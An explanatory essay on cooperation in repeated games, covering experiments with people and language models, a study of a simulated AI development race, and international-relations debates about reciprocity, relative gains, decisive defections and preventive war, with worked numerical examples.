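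### How δ and the payoffs affect cooperation

Players can be lenient only if they cooperate to begin with. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled data from many experiments without a fixed last round and found that cooperation is more likely where it can be an equilibrium. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó) compared games that ended at random with games of fixed length and found that a longer shadow of the future reduced opportunistic play by roughly as much as theory predicts. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette) found that where δ is too low for any cooperative equilibrium, cooperation declines with experience towards the low levels typical of a single round.

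A δ above the grim-trigger threshold is not enough for cooperation, because a player may still doubt that the partner will cooperate. The economists Matthias Blonski and Giancarlo Spagnolo proposed a stricter test. Suppose Ann thinks Ben is equally likely to play tit-for-tat or always defect. Under their test, she must do better by playing tit-for-tat herself than by always defecting.

If Ben plays tit-for-tat, she gains R/(1 − δ) − T − δP/(1 − δ) by playing it too, instead of always defecting. If he always defects, she loses P − S in the first round and nothing after that. With equal chances, the gain must be at least as large as the loss, which simplifies to:

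**δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S)**

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is 3/5, compared with 1/2 for grim trigger. Unlike the grim-trigger condition, it also depends on S, because Ann must consider what she loses by trusting a defector. At δ = 0.6, she needs to believe there is at least a one in two chance that Ben will reciprocate. At δ = 0.9, a one in 17 chance is enough. Blonski and Spagnolo's later work and Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiments both support this test in games without errors. The test was less accurate in the noisy games at Harvard, where the biggest rise in cooperation came at a benefit of 4 points, lower than the test predicted.

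People also retaliate faster when the game has no errors. Permanent defection and tit-for-tat accounted for most of the behaviour in Dal Bó and Fréchette's own experiments, where δ was 1/2 or 3/4. Such estimates are less certain than they look, because two players who cooperate throughout an error-free game never show how they would have responded to a defection.

### Language models in the same game

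In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues paired GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now old, with a partner that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. It behaved the same way when the researchers changed the order and names of the options, or the units of the payoffs.

The game had a known last round, so backward induction also recommends defection, and this behavior may not be a grudge. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which is the highest-scoring response to a partner that never retaliates. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperation in round 3. The payoffs had not changed, so a possible innocent explanation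 was enough to alter the model's play, as it had been for the people at Harvard. The researchers used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, so these results cover only a few prompts and are weak evidence of how often GPT-4 would forgive in general.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments with the standard payoffs. Language models made almost 32,000 decisions across them. In six of the tournaments, two language models played against ten fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. After each of the first four phases, successful players multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out. The last tournament had three language models, a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy, and a player that moved at random.

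The table gives the percentage of rounds in which a model cooperated after it had cooperated and its partner had defected. The game had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round.

| Model | Against fixed strategies | With a random player added in each phase | Mostly against language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 15.5 | 23.4 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 3.4 | 11.0 | 9.1 |
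| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | not entered | not entered | 62.6 |

These rates cover every such round, including those after a partner's fifth or tenth defection, so they aren't directly comparable with the Harvard figures for a first defection. The researchers ran each tournament once, and the opponents changed from column to column, which may account for part of the rise in GPT-4o mini's rate. But the three models in the last column faced the same opponents, and the highest rate was still almost seven times the lowest. Against the fixed strategies, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated again after mutual defection less than 10 percent of the time.

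The models also differed in how they played when the game was likely to end soon. In one tournament the game had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, which puts δ at 0.25, too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2 percent of its moves, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 percent and had died out by the third of the five phases.

Other recent work adds little about first defections. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered models against 240 classical strategies and switched some opponents' strategies mid-game. Their table shows the best model adjusting in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, but elsewhere they write that the models adapted more slowly than people. Only ten people took part. Pal and colleagues obtained a noisy win-stay, lose-shift strategy from one model, but few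 of the Harvard participants played that way. Companies have since replaced the three models that Payne and Alloui-Cros tested, and the differences among those models are a good reason not to predict how a newer one would treat a defector without testing it.

### A race to develop AI

In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gets a better score but no lasting advantage, whereas in a race, a player who moves faster stays ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and 340 finished. South Africans made up 44 percent of the analysed sample.

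Each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against one other. In every round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The winner received 100 points, worth £2, but risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

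The payoffs within a round form a game called Deadlock, not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two Safe players got 1 point each, and two Unsafe players got 2 each. A lone Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe rival 0.6. The order is T > P > R > S, so both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The prize and the risk of a setback change this over the whole race. The table shows a player's expected total points if both players stick to one choice throughout.

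| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At the two higher risks, this is a stag hunt, since each player does best by matching the other and both prefer that they both play Safe. But players could switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round. A single Unsafe move against a rival who always played Safe would win the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent maximum, that move would carry only a 10 percent risk of a setback. The rival could catch up with one Unsafe move, unless the race ended first.

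Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent at both 60 and 90 percent. The data did not support either of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han made before collecting it: that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices.

The clearest other pattern was that participants copied their rivals. Among those who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 80 to 90 percent higher if the rival had just played Unsafe.

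The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each further step a participant was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe (p = 0.048). When the researchers left the participant's first-round choice out of the analysis, the estimate shrank and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Falling behind may well push people towards risk, but this experiment much more strongly supports the simpler finding that one player's unsafe move tends to be followed by another. Even that is an association, because each choice also reflects everything that happened earlier in the race.

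### From small stakes to governments

Experimenters can vary one condition at a time to identify causes that are hard to isolate in diplomatic history. The Harvard experiment is good evidence that people are slower to retaliate when a defection might be an error. But it can't be used to estimate how often a government would let a breach pass, because players risked so little by being lenient. A player who cooperated once more with a defector lost 2 points, or about seven cents, and no defection could remove a player from the game or reduce their power to retaliate in the next round. A government that waits for a second breach in case the first was a mistake may be risking its security.

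The Harvard players also knew the exact error rate, whereas governments have to guess how often an apparent violation is an accident. The players were strangers who could not talk, while governments can demand an explanation and consult a long record of each other's conduct, which might make an honest mistake easier to excuse. But governments also have allies and voters watching, who may see leniency as weakness.

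The repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas also differed from relations between states in that a partner's extra points could not hurt the victim later, so players had little reason to care who was ahead. A state that gains from a broken agreement may be able to turn that gain into military power.

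## Why liberals and realists disagree about reciprocity between states

Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1980s over how often fears of this kind keep states from cooperating. Both sides begin from anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to enforce their bargains. As Oye observes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), states have fought wars and run arms races under anarchy, but they have also limited their arms and agreed on tariff truces. Anarchy was present in all these cases, so it can't explain why states cooperated in some and not in others.

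Liberals in this debate are scholars who think reciprocity can largely make up for the lack of a central authority over states, especially with the help of international institutions. Realists think that a state must put its own survival first because it cannot rely on anyone else to rescue it, and that this makes it a much warier partner than the players in Axelrod's tournaments. The two sides disagree most about whether a state can still defend itself after its partner has cheated it or gained more than it did.

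### The liberal case

Liberals apply the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to governments, which usually expect to keep dealing with each other. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) gives the example of spy satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union could leave each other's satellites alone because each expected to lose its own if it attacked.

Oye argues that reciprocity can work only if both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both superpowers had preferred an arms race to arms control, threats of retaliation could not have produced a treaty, because neither would have minded losing it. This situation is called Deadlock, and players faced it within each round of the AI race experiment. Oye advises scholars who observe a conflict to consider Deadlock before they look for a missed opportunity to cooperate.

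The payoffs must also stay much the same from one round to the next. Military budgets usually meet this condition, since one year's spending rarely changes what the other side can do the next year. A surprise attack doesn't meet it if attackers have the advantage, because the attack changes the payoffs in every later round. Some economic decisions don't meet it either. Under the gold-exchange standard, for example, governments held each other's currencies as reserves, so a devaluation could impose a large loss on the holders all at once.

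For reciprocity to work, governments must be able to recognise a defection and respond to it. Recognising one can be difficult when the two sides disagree about what is allowed, as the superpowers did during détente, the easing of tension between them in the 1970s. Responding can also be difficult. For example, a government that wants to cancel a weapon in return for a rival's restraint may meet resistance from its own arms suppliers and defence planners.

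Retaliation also becomes harder to direct at the defector alone as the number of players grows. Oye imagines 20 prisoners instead of two, any one of whom can convict all the others by confessing. If the others punish a confession by confessing next time, they hurt everyone, including those who kept silent. The European alliances of 1914 created a similar problem, because retaliating against one member meant retaliating against the whole alliance. In such cases, retaliation meant to contain defection can spread it.

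Liberals look to institutions for help with these problems. Agreed rules make it clearer what counts as a defection, and an international body can collect information and direct punishment at the state responsible. The members of NATO and Japan, for example, kept a common list of goods they would not sell to the Soviet Union, so a member could sell anything else without giving the others cause to retaliate. Governments can also link issues, so that a state tempted by a one-time gain in monetary policy risks losing the benefits of continuing trade.

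Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, likewise concluded that reciprocity's success depends on institutions and on the links between issues. They warned that retaliation can hit the wrong party and that reciprocity can lead to feuds. For retaliation to work, states must be able to identify the defector and direct the punishment at it, and they must have enough reason to accept the losses that punishing it brings them.

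Robert Keohane's 1986 article *Reciprocity in International Relations* distinguishes two forms of reciprocity. Under specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of equal value in a strict order, much as tit-for-tat players do. Under diffuse reciprocity, a state contributes to a group and expects its members to treat it well in general, without demanding an equal return each time. Specific reciprocity leaves little room for exploitation, but the partners can quarrel endlessly over whether an exchange was equal. Diffuse reciprocity avoids many of these quarrels but makes it easier to take without giving, so it suits states that already accept some obligations to one another.

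### Relative gains

Joseph Grieco challenged the liberal case in 1988 by arguing that cheating is only one obstacle to cooperation. Under anarchy, a partner may later become an enemy, and a state's safety depends on its strength relative to others. An agreement that benefits both states can therefore leave one of them less safe if the other gains more. A state might refuse such an agreement even if it were certain its partner would never cheat.

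Grieco expressed this by changing what players care about. If V is a state's own payoff and W is its partner's, the state values the outcome at:

**U = V − k(W − V)**

The number k measures how much the state minds falling behind. If k is 0, the state cares only about its own payoff, as in the ordinary game. If k is 1 and the payoffs are the standard ones, mutual cooperation is still worth 3 and mutual defection 1, because neither side falls behind. But defecting on a cooperator is worth 10 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector −5 instead of 0. The minimum δ for grim trigger therefore rises from 1/2 to 7/9. Concern about relative gains makes cooperation harder here, but patient states can still sustain it if they gain equally.

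Unequal gains are more damaging. Suppose Ann and Ben now lead governments, and an agreement would give her 3 points per round and him 5. With k at 1, Ann values the agreement at 3 − (5 − 3), or 1, the same as she would get from mutual defection. However patient she is, Ben can't deter her from defecting by threatening to end the agreement, because she would lose nothing if it ended.

An obvious solution is for Ben to give Ann 1 point per round, leaving each with 4. Fearon points out that relative gains can block an agreement only if the states can't divide the benefits in a way that preserves the balance between them, and that realists had not explained why they couldn't. Grieco responded in 1993 that states do sometimes receive unequal gains and that it was implausible to expect them to routinely solve the problem by bargaining. Realists have a better explanation in uncertainty, because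 a very cautious state that can't predict who will gain more might prefer no agreement to any of the divisions on offer.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that relative gains matter much less when there are more than two states. Compared with mutual defection, the agreement gives Ann 2 more points per round and Ben 4 more. Suppose other countries gain nothing from it and Ann compares her gain with the average gain of all the others. If Ben's is the only other country, she falls 2 points behind. With a third country, the average is 2 and she keeps level. With five countries in all, the average is 1 and she comes out ahead. A government that refused such agreements would fall behind those that accepted them, so even one that cared only about its relative position would have reason to cooperate. This reply is weaker when two states are far stronger than the rest, as in the Cold War, because each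 then has only one rival that matters much.

There is also little evidence that concern about relative gains has prevented agreements. Grieco studied negotiations between the United States and the European Community over non-tariff trade barriers and found that both sides bargained hard for advantage. Fearon objects that neither side showed much sign of fearing that the other would use its gains for military threats or economic extortion, and without such a fear, wanting the larger share is ordinary bargaining.

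Fearon nevertheless thinks the realists identified a real problem, which he describes as one of commitment. If Ben could bind himself never to use his extra strength against Ann, she would have no reason to mind his larger gain. Tit-for-tat can't replace that promise, because by the time Ben uses his strength against her, Ann may be too weak for her retaliation to matter. He could become strong enough to defect decisively because both of them kept the original agreement.

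### The danger of being cheated

John Mearsheimer, another realist, argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994–95) that cheating is especially dangerous in military affairs because weapons can shift the balance of power quickly. A state that cheats on an arms agreement may briefly be able to defeat its victim, and a defeated state may be unable to retaliate in the next round. Governments that foresee this will be reluctant to enter agreements that would benefit both sides if both kept them.

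Lipson had already used a similar contrast in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* to explain why states find it easier to cooperate over trade than over arms. If a partner secretly subsidises its exports, the victim loses some sales and can respond when it finds out. In security affairs, the loss may be immediate and grave, and monitoring is often poor. Opponents of SALT II, a 1979 treaty to limit American and Soviet nuclear forces, stressed how hard it would be to check Soviet compliance. Lipson also noted that the superpowers found it harder to cooperate on nuclear weapons as each grew more afraid of a first strike, even though that was when they most needed to cooperate.

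By Blonski and Spagnolo's test, when δ was 0.9 and S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, was 0, a one in 17 chance that the partner would reciprocate was enough to justify cooperating. If S were −15, the chance would have to be at least one in two. A liberal and a realist can thus agree about how much the future matters and still disagree about whether to trust a rival, because they differ over how much they would lose if the rival defected.

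Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* why being exploited harms some states more than others. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its rival does next instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign of hostility. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor on the Continent had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states' politics before a threat could develop.

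People can also disagree about how vulnerable the same state is. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the United States would remain safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

A vulnerable state that arms itself may frighten its neighbours, even if it only wants to keep what it has. Jervis calls this the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Its severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

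| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states arm and act like aggressors. | A milder dilemma, and the commonest case in history. Peaceful states can often be secure together. |
| **Weapons look different** | Aggression is possible, but offensive weapons give warning of it. | The safest case. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

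Jervis's examples of defensive weapons that look different from offensive ones include missiles on submarines. A land-based missile could destroy an enemy's missiles in a first strike or its cities in retaliation, so a rival couldn't tell which use its owner intended. Submarine missiles, at least in the 1970s, were poorly suited to finding and destroying other submarines, so each superpower could add more of them without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

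When attack is easier than defense, a state has good reason to respond to a suspected defection at once. If it waits for unambiguous evidence that a rival is arming, the war may be over before its own new weapons reach the army.

Leaders' beliefs matter as much as technology. Before 1914, most European leaders thought that attackers had a great advantage, so in a crisis each government had a reason to strike first. The war proved them wrong, because trenches and machine guns strongly favoured defenders. Jervis argues that if governments had known this, they could have manned their defences without giving others a reason to attack. He accepts that war might have come anyway, but not because governments feared being attacked first.

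Keohane and Lisa Martin answered Mearsheimer in 1995 that institutions can help in security as well as in trade, because they supply information that governments need in both. Jervis's analysis partly supports this. He thinks that inspection can relieve immediate fears and warn of later dangers, but that even perfect inspection can't guarantee that a peaceful rival will stay peaceful. Fearon notes that when the superpowers began to bargain seriously over nuclear arms in the early 1960s, they chose to ban atmospheric tests, which each side could easily detect and answer in kind.

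Warning of a defection helps a victim only if it can still respond. Fearon doubts that tit-for-tat can protect power-sharing agreements after civil wars, because a faction that gains control of the state may be able to eliminate its opponents or permanently weaken them with a single defection.

### Why patience can delay an agreement

Liberals think states are more likely to cooperate when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Fearon agrees that a long future makes agreements easier to enforce, but argues that it can also make them harder to reach. There are usually many possible agreements that both states would prefer to no agreement, and they have to settle on one before they can enforce it. The longer they expect it to last, the more each stands to gain by holding out for better terms.

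In his model, two states must choose between two deals, each favouring a different state. Both lose out until one gives in and they reach an agreement. They then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under grim trigger, in which a defector gains until the other side detects the defection and responds.

Let Δ be the length of that delay in years and r the annual rate at which the states discount the future. A state receives z per year from the agreement and a per year while it defects undetected, and it loses c per year when both defect. We can write Fearon's condition for keeping the agreement as:

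**e^(−rΔ) ≥ (a − z)/(a + c)**

This is the grim-trigger condition with a in place of T, z in place of R and −c in place of P. The discount factor δ is now e^(−rΔ), so a round lasts as long as it takes to detect and answer a defection. Faster detection therefore makes an agreement easier to enforce, just as greater patience does.

Patience has the opposite effect on the bargaining. Suppose each state loses 5 points a year without an agreement, gets 0 a year from the worse deal and gets 1 a year from the better deal. In the equilibrium with the longest delays, the states take an average of 1/(10r) years to agree, where r is the annual discount rate. That is one year at a discount rate of 10 percent and ten years at 1 percent. A more patient state values a permanently better deal more and minds waiting less, so it gives in later.

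This result depends partly on the assumption that only two deals are possible. In standard models where states can offer any compromise and know each other's costs, they agree at once. Long delays can return when each state is unsure how much the other would lose without an agreement, because a state can hold out to show that it can do without one.

Some negotiations fit this pattern. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired. Fearon sees similar reasoning in the early nuclear arms race. In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. Both superpowers expected a long rivalry and found the arms race costly,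 so a simple version of the liberal theory would have predicted an agreement. Poor monitoring was also an obstacle in the 1950s, but Fearon thinks the dispute over terms mattered more.

Many studies of negotiations find that governments argue far more about terms than about the risk of cheating. Fearon warns that these studies are biased against the realists, because governments that expect an agreement to be unenforceable have little reason to negotiate seriously. Researchers who look only at serious negotiations will therefore miss the cases in which fear of cheating mattered most. Similarly, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that if states sign treaties promising only what they expect to be able to enforce, a good record of compliance may mean only that they promised little.

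## When one defection is decisive

In Fearon's example, a faction that seizes the state after a civil war has little to fear from retaliation once its opponents can no longer fight. A defection is decisive in this way if the defector's gain, G, is greater than the largest loss, L, that the victim is still able and willing to impose in return. G is the gain compared with continuing to cooperate, before any retaliation, and later losses in L are discounted by δ.

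With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), a player who defects against a cooperator gains G = T − R = 2 points in that round. If the victim plays grim trigger, and so never cooperates again, the defector's later loss is L = δ(R − P)/(1 − δ), which is 18 points when the discount factor δ is 0.9. The defection would become decisive if the gain rose above 18 points, or if the victim could inflict less than one-ninth of the 18-point loss.

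A low δ can have the same effect. At δ = 0.4, L is only about 1.3, because the defector cares little about later rounds. An extreme case is the buyer who never meant to place another order. Rival states usually care about the future, so for them the greater danger is a defection that destroys the victim's power to retaliate. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that if one side can eliminate the other, the two are no longer playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

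### Large gains, first strikes and breakouts

A large one-time gain is not necessarily decisive. If T were 15, Ann would immediately gain 12 points by defecting on Ben, but he could still make her lose 18. A government that defaults on a large debt may be in this position, since lenders can refuse it credit for years.

A state has a first-strike advantage if it does better by attacking than by waiting to be attacked. The attack is decisive only if it also leaves the victim unable to hit back hard enough. A nuclear strike that destroyed nine-tenths of a rival's land-based missiles would give the attacker a great military advantage, but the rival's submarines could still destroy the attacker's cities.

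Grieco's concern with relative gains is different again, because it arises even when both sides keep the agreement and nobody defects.

A breakout is a rapid or secret advance past an agreed limit, meant to succeed before others can respond. It is decisive only if it outlasts the response window, the time in which a response can still help. A state that secretly builds a hundred missiles over the limit has broken out, but its rival may be able to build a hundred more too. Even a long lead can be reversed. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

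The same act can be decisive against one side and not the other. Jervis quotes Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary before the First World War, who told the king that if the German fleet became superior to Britain's, the German army could conquer Britain. No British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. The British navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade, but Germany would survive those losses.

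Decisive defections between states are probably uncommon, because states are much harder to destroy than people. Jervis cites Adam Smith's reply to a friend who feared that war would ruin England: "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation." The possibility can still matter a lot, because a player may defect even if the chance of winning everything is only modest.

### How small a chance is enough

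Suppose, as an illustration, that Ann's defection is decisive with probability q. If it is, she receives W in total, counting this round and all later ones. If it isn't, Ben plays grim trigger, and she receives T now and P from then on. She has no reason to defect as long as:

**R/(1 − δ) ≥ qW + (1 − q)[T + δP/(1 − δ)]**

With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and an unsuccessful defection is worth 14. If a successful defection is worth W = 100, Ann will cooperate only if 30 ≥ 100q + 14(1 − q), so q can be at most 16/86, or about 0.19. She will therefore defect even if she thinks she has only a 20% chance of success. This limit on q falls quickly as W increases.

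| Value of a decisive defection (W) | Highest q at which Ann cooperates |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

In the ordinary game, a player who is patient enough will resist any finite temptation. That is no longer true if a decisive defection also pays off in every later round. Suppose that winning gives Ann w points per round forever, starting now, so that W = w/(1 − δ). Multiplying the condition by (1 − δ) and solving for q gives:

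**q ≤ [R − (1 − δ)T − δP] / [w − (1 − δ)T − δP]**

As δ approaches 1, the terms in T disappear and the limit approaches (R − P)/(w − P). If w is 11, this equals 2/10, or 0.2.

| δ | Highest q at which Ann cooperates, if w = 11 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.197 |

More patience still helps, but each increase helps less. If q is above 0.2, Ann will defect however much she values the future, because a long future makes both victory and peace more valuable.

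Fear of being defeated strengthens the temptation to defect. If W = 100 and δ = 0.9 as before, but there is also a 5 percent chance after each round that Ben will defeat Ann and leave her with nothing, her effective δ falls to 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855, unless she defeats him first. Cooperation is then worth about 20.7 points to her instead of 30, while W stays at 100 because a defeated Ben can no longer threaten her. The limit on q falls from 0.19 to 0.11. Ben can reason the same way about Ann, so each has more reason to defect because the other might.

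Governments must estimate q and W from intelligence and guesses about technology, and they must also guess what their rivals believe. If Ann thinks q is 0.1 and Ben thinks it is 0.3, their agreement will fail even though they face the same facts and are equally patient.

### Powell's model of cooperation and force

So far, W has been a prize of fixed size. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) explains where W might come from by modeling states that can turn their gains into military force. These states care only about their own payoffs, but their circumstances can still make them worry about who gains more. If the losses from fighting are small enough, a state can use the gains from cheating to attack, and cooperation fails. If the losses are too large for an attack to be worthwhile, cooperation becomes possible again.

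Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that Ann and Ben now lead states that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9. Before each new round, either can attack. If they scored the same in the last round, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If one has just defected on the other, the defector spends its gains on arms and has a 90 percent chance. The winner takes the 6 points per round that the two could have earned together, worth 60 in all, and the loser gets nothing. If they fight, each side also loses c points.

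While both players cooperate, neither has a reason to attack, because an attack would be worth 30 − c and continued cooperation is worth 30. But if Ann defects first, an attack is then worth 54 − c to her and permanent mutual defection is worth 10, so she will attack if c is below 44. Defecting and then attacking is worth 5 + 0.9(54 − c) to her, so cooperation is at least as good only if c is about 26 or more.

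| Cost of fighting (c) | Value of defecting | Value of cooperating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.6 | 30 | Cooperation fails and the states fight. |
| 22 | 33.8 | 30 | Cooperation fails, but neither state attacks. |
| 30 | 26.6 | 30 | Cooperation can last, although a defector would attack. |
| 50 | 14 | 30 | Cooperation can last, and even a defector would not attack. |

When c is 22, two equally strong states that are already defecting prefer to stay at peace, because an attack would be worth 8 to either and peace is worth 10. But neither can risk cooperating, since the other could exploit that and then attack with a 90 percent chance of winning. Each minds falling behind only because of what the other could do with its lead, but an observer who saw no war might conclude that they simply disliked falling behind.

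Powell therefore treats liberal and realist theories largely as special cases of one model. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* draws on his later work to argue that the two schools mistook an effect for a cause. Grieco's k measures how much a state minds falling behind, but on this view k must itself be explained, for example by how easy attack is compared with defence.

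Whether cooperation survives depends on how much a defection raises Ann's chance of winning, as well as on the cost of fighting. If a successful defection raised her chance to only 60 percent, cooperation could survive whenever c was above about 8. The example leaves out extortion. Ben might avoid a war he expected to lose by giving Ann most of what she wanted. That would make her defection more profitable, since she would gain from her strength without having to fight.

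### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

A state may also defect because it expects to become too weak to defend itself later. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon traced this motive for preventive war to a commitment problem, in which a rising state can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. He later attributed fears of unequal gains to the same problem. Powell (2004) notes that such problems can arise even when both sides have complete information, so better intelligence alone can't solve them.

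Suppose that Ann and Ben divide 10 points per round, worth 100 in all at δ = 0.9. In a war, each would lose 15 points and the winner would take everything. Ben has a 70 percent chance of winning today but only a 30 percent chance from the next round on. Fighting now is worth 70 − 15, or 55 points, to him.

To keep the peace, Ann could give Ben all 10 points in this round. From the next round on, however, Ben could expect only 30 − 15, or 15 points, from a war, and Ann would have no reason to give him more than that. Her offer is worth 10 + 0.9 × 15, or 23.5 points, which is less than he expects from attacking now, so Ben attacks.

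Both would prefer an agreement that gave him 60 points and Ann 40, since she can expect only 15 from a war today. But she can't give him 60 points in a single round, and he can't rely on her to give him the rest later.

If Ben's decline were slower, Ann could compensate him for it. With these numbers, she can keep the peace as long as his chance of winning in the next round is at least 65 percent. Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, can explain preventive wars, first strikes, and wars over territory that would make its holder stronger. A decisive defection shifts power especially abruptly, and a state that expects one has a reason to defect first.

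An attacker can overestimate both a threat and how much one preventive strike will reduce it. In June 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that was not yet operating, fearing that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no determined nuclear weapons programme before the attack, and that the attack led it to begin one in secret.

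### War without any misunderstanding

Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas showed that a long future can lead to war even between equally strong states that expect to stay so and know everything about each other. In their model, from *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000), each side must keep arming to protect its share of a peaceful settlement. War is destructive, but the winner can stop arming against the loser, and those savings are worth more to states that care more about the future.

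Suppose Ann and Ben share a resource that yields 10 points per round. Each receives 5 and spends 2 on arms, which leaves 3. They can't agree to disarm, because each would gain by arming in secret. If they fight, each still spends 2 on arms in the first round, and the war permanently destroys a fifth of the resource. The winner then gets 8 points per round, and each has an even chance of winning.

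Peace is worth 3/(1 − δ) to each of them, and war is worth 4/(1 − δ) − 2. At δ = 0.4, peace is worth 5 points and war about 4.7. At δ = 0.9, peace is worth 30 points and war 38. Both prefer war whenever δ is above 1/2, even though grim trigger can sustain cooperation in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma when δ is at least 1/2.

Coe, in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, similarly argues that peace sometimes costs more than war, so some wars leave both sides better off in expectation. In *International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2023), war also prevents the two states from trading. If trade were worth another 1.5 points per round to Ann and Ben, peace would be better than war at every δ.

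The case for war also depends on the winner having no other enemies. If the winner had to keep spending 2 points per round on arms against other states, neither Ann nor Ben would want to fight, however patient they were. Defeating one rival may alarm several others, so this assumption will often be false.

### Dividing an exchange into small steps

The best-known remedy is to reduce the gain from each defection. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling imagined two parties who each promise to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money. If they take turns making small contributions instead, neither has to risk more than one contribution at a time.

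Suppose Ann and Ben want to swap goods. Each values their own at 60 points and the other's at 100, so each would gain 40 from a complete exchange. If they exchanged everything at once and Ann cheated, she would receive Ben's goods and keep her own, for a gain of 100, and Ben would have nothing left to withhold.

Dividing the exchange into ten equal steps doesn't solve this problem if both parties know which step is last. Each then expects the other to defect at that step, so by backward induction neither has a reason to cooperate at any earlier step.

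The steps must instead shrink, so that both parties always have enough left to lose by cheating. If either party cheats, the exchange stops for good. At δ = 0.9, Ann and Ben can each hand over at most a third of what remains in each step. If Ann cheated in the first step, her entire gain would be the goods she received in that step, worth about 33 points to her. The whole exchange would also be worth about 33 points to her if she continued honestly, so she would have no reason to cheat. The same holds at every later step.

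In general, each step can safely transfer at most 1 − 0.6/δ of the remaining goods, so less patient parties must go more slowly, and no step is safe if δ is 0.6 or less. After ten steps at δ = 0.9, about 98 percent of the goods have changed hands. The exchange never quite finishes, and each party loses about 7 of the 40 points they could have gained because of the delay. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002), Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas studied a related problem in which players can increase their cooperation but can't reduce it later. They also found that cooperation should grow gradually, and that in many cases it stops short of the level best for both.

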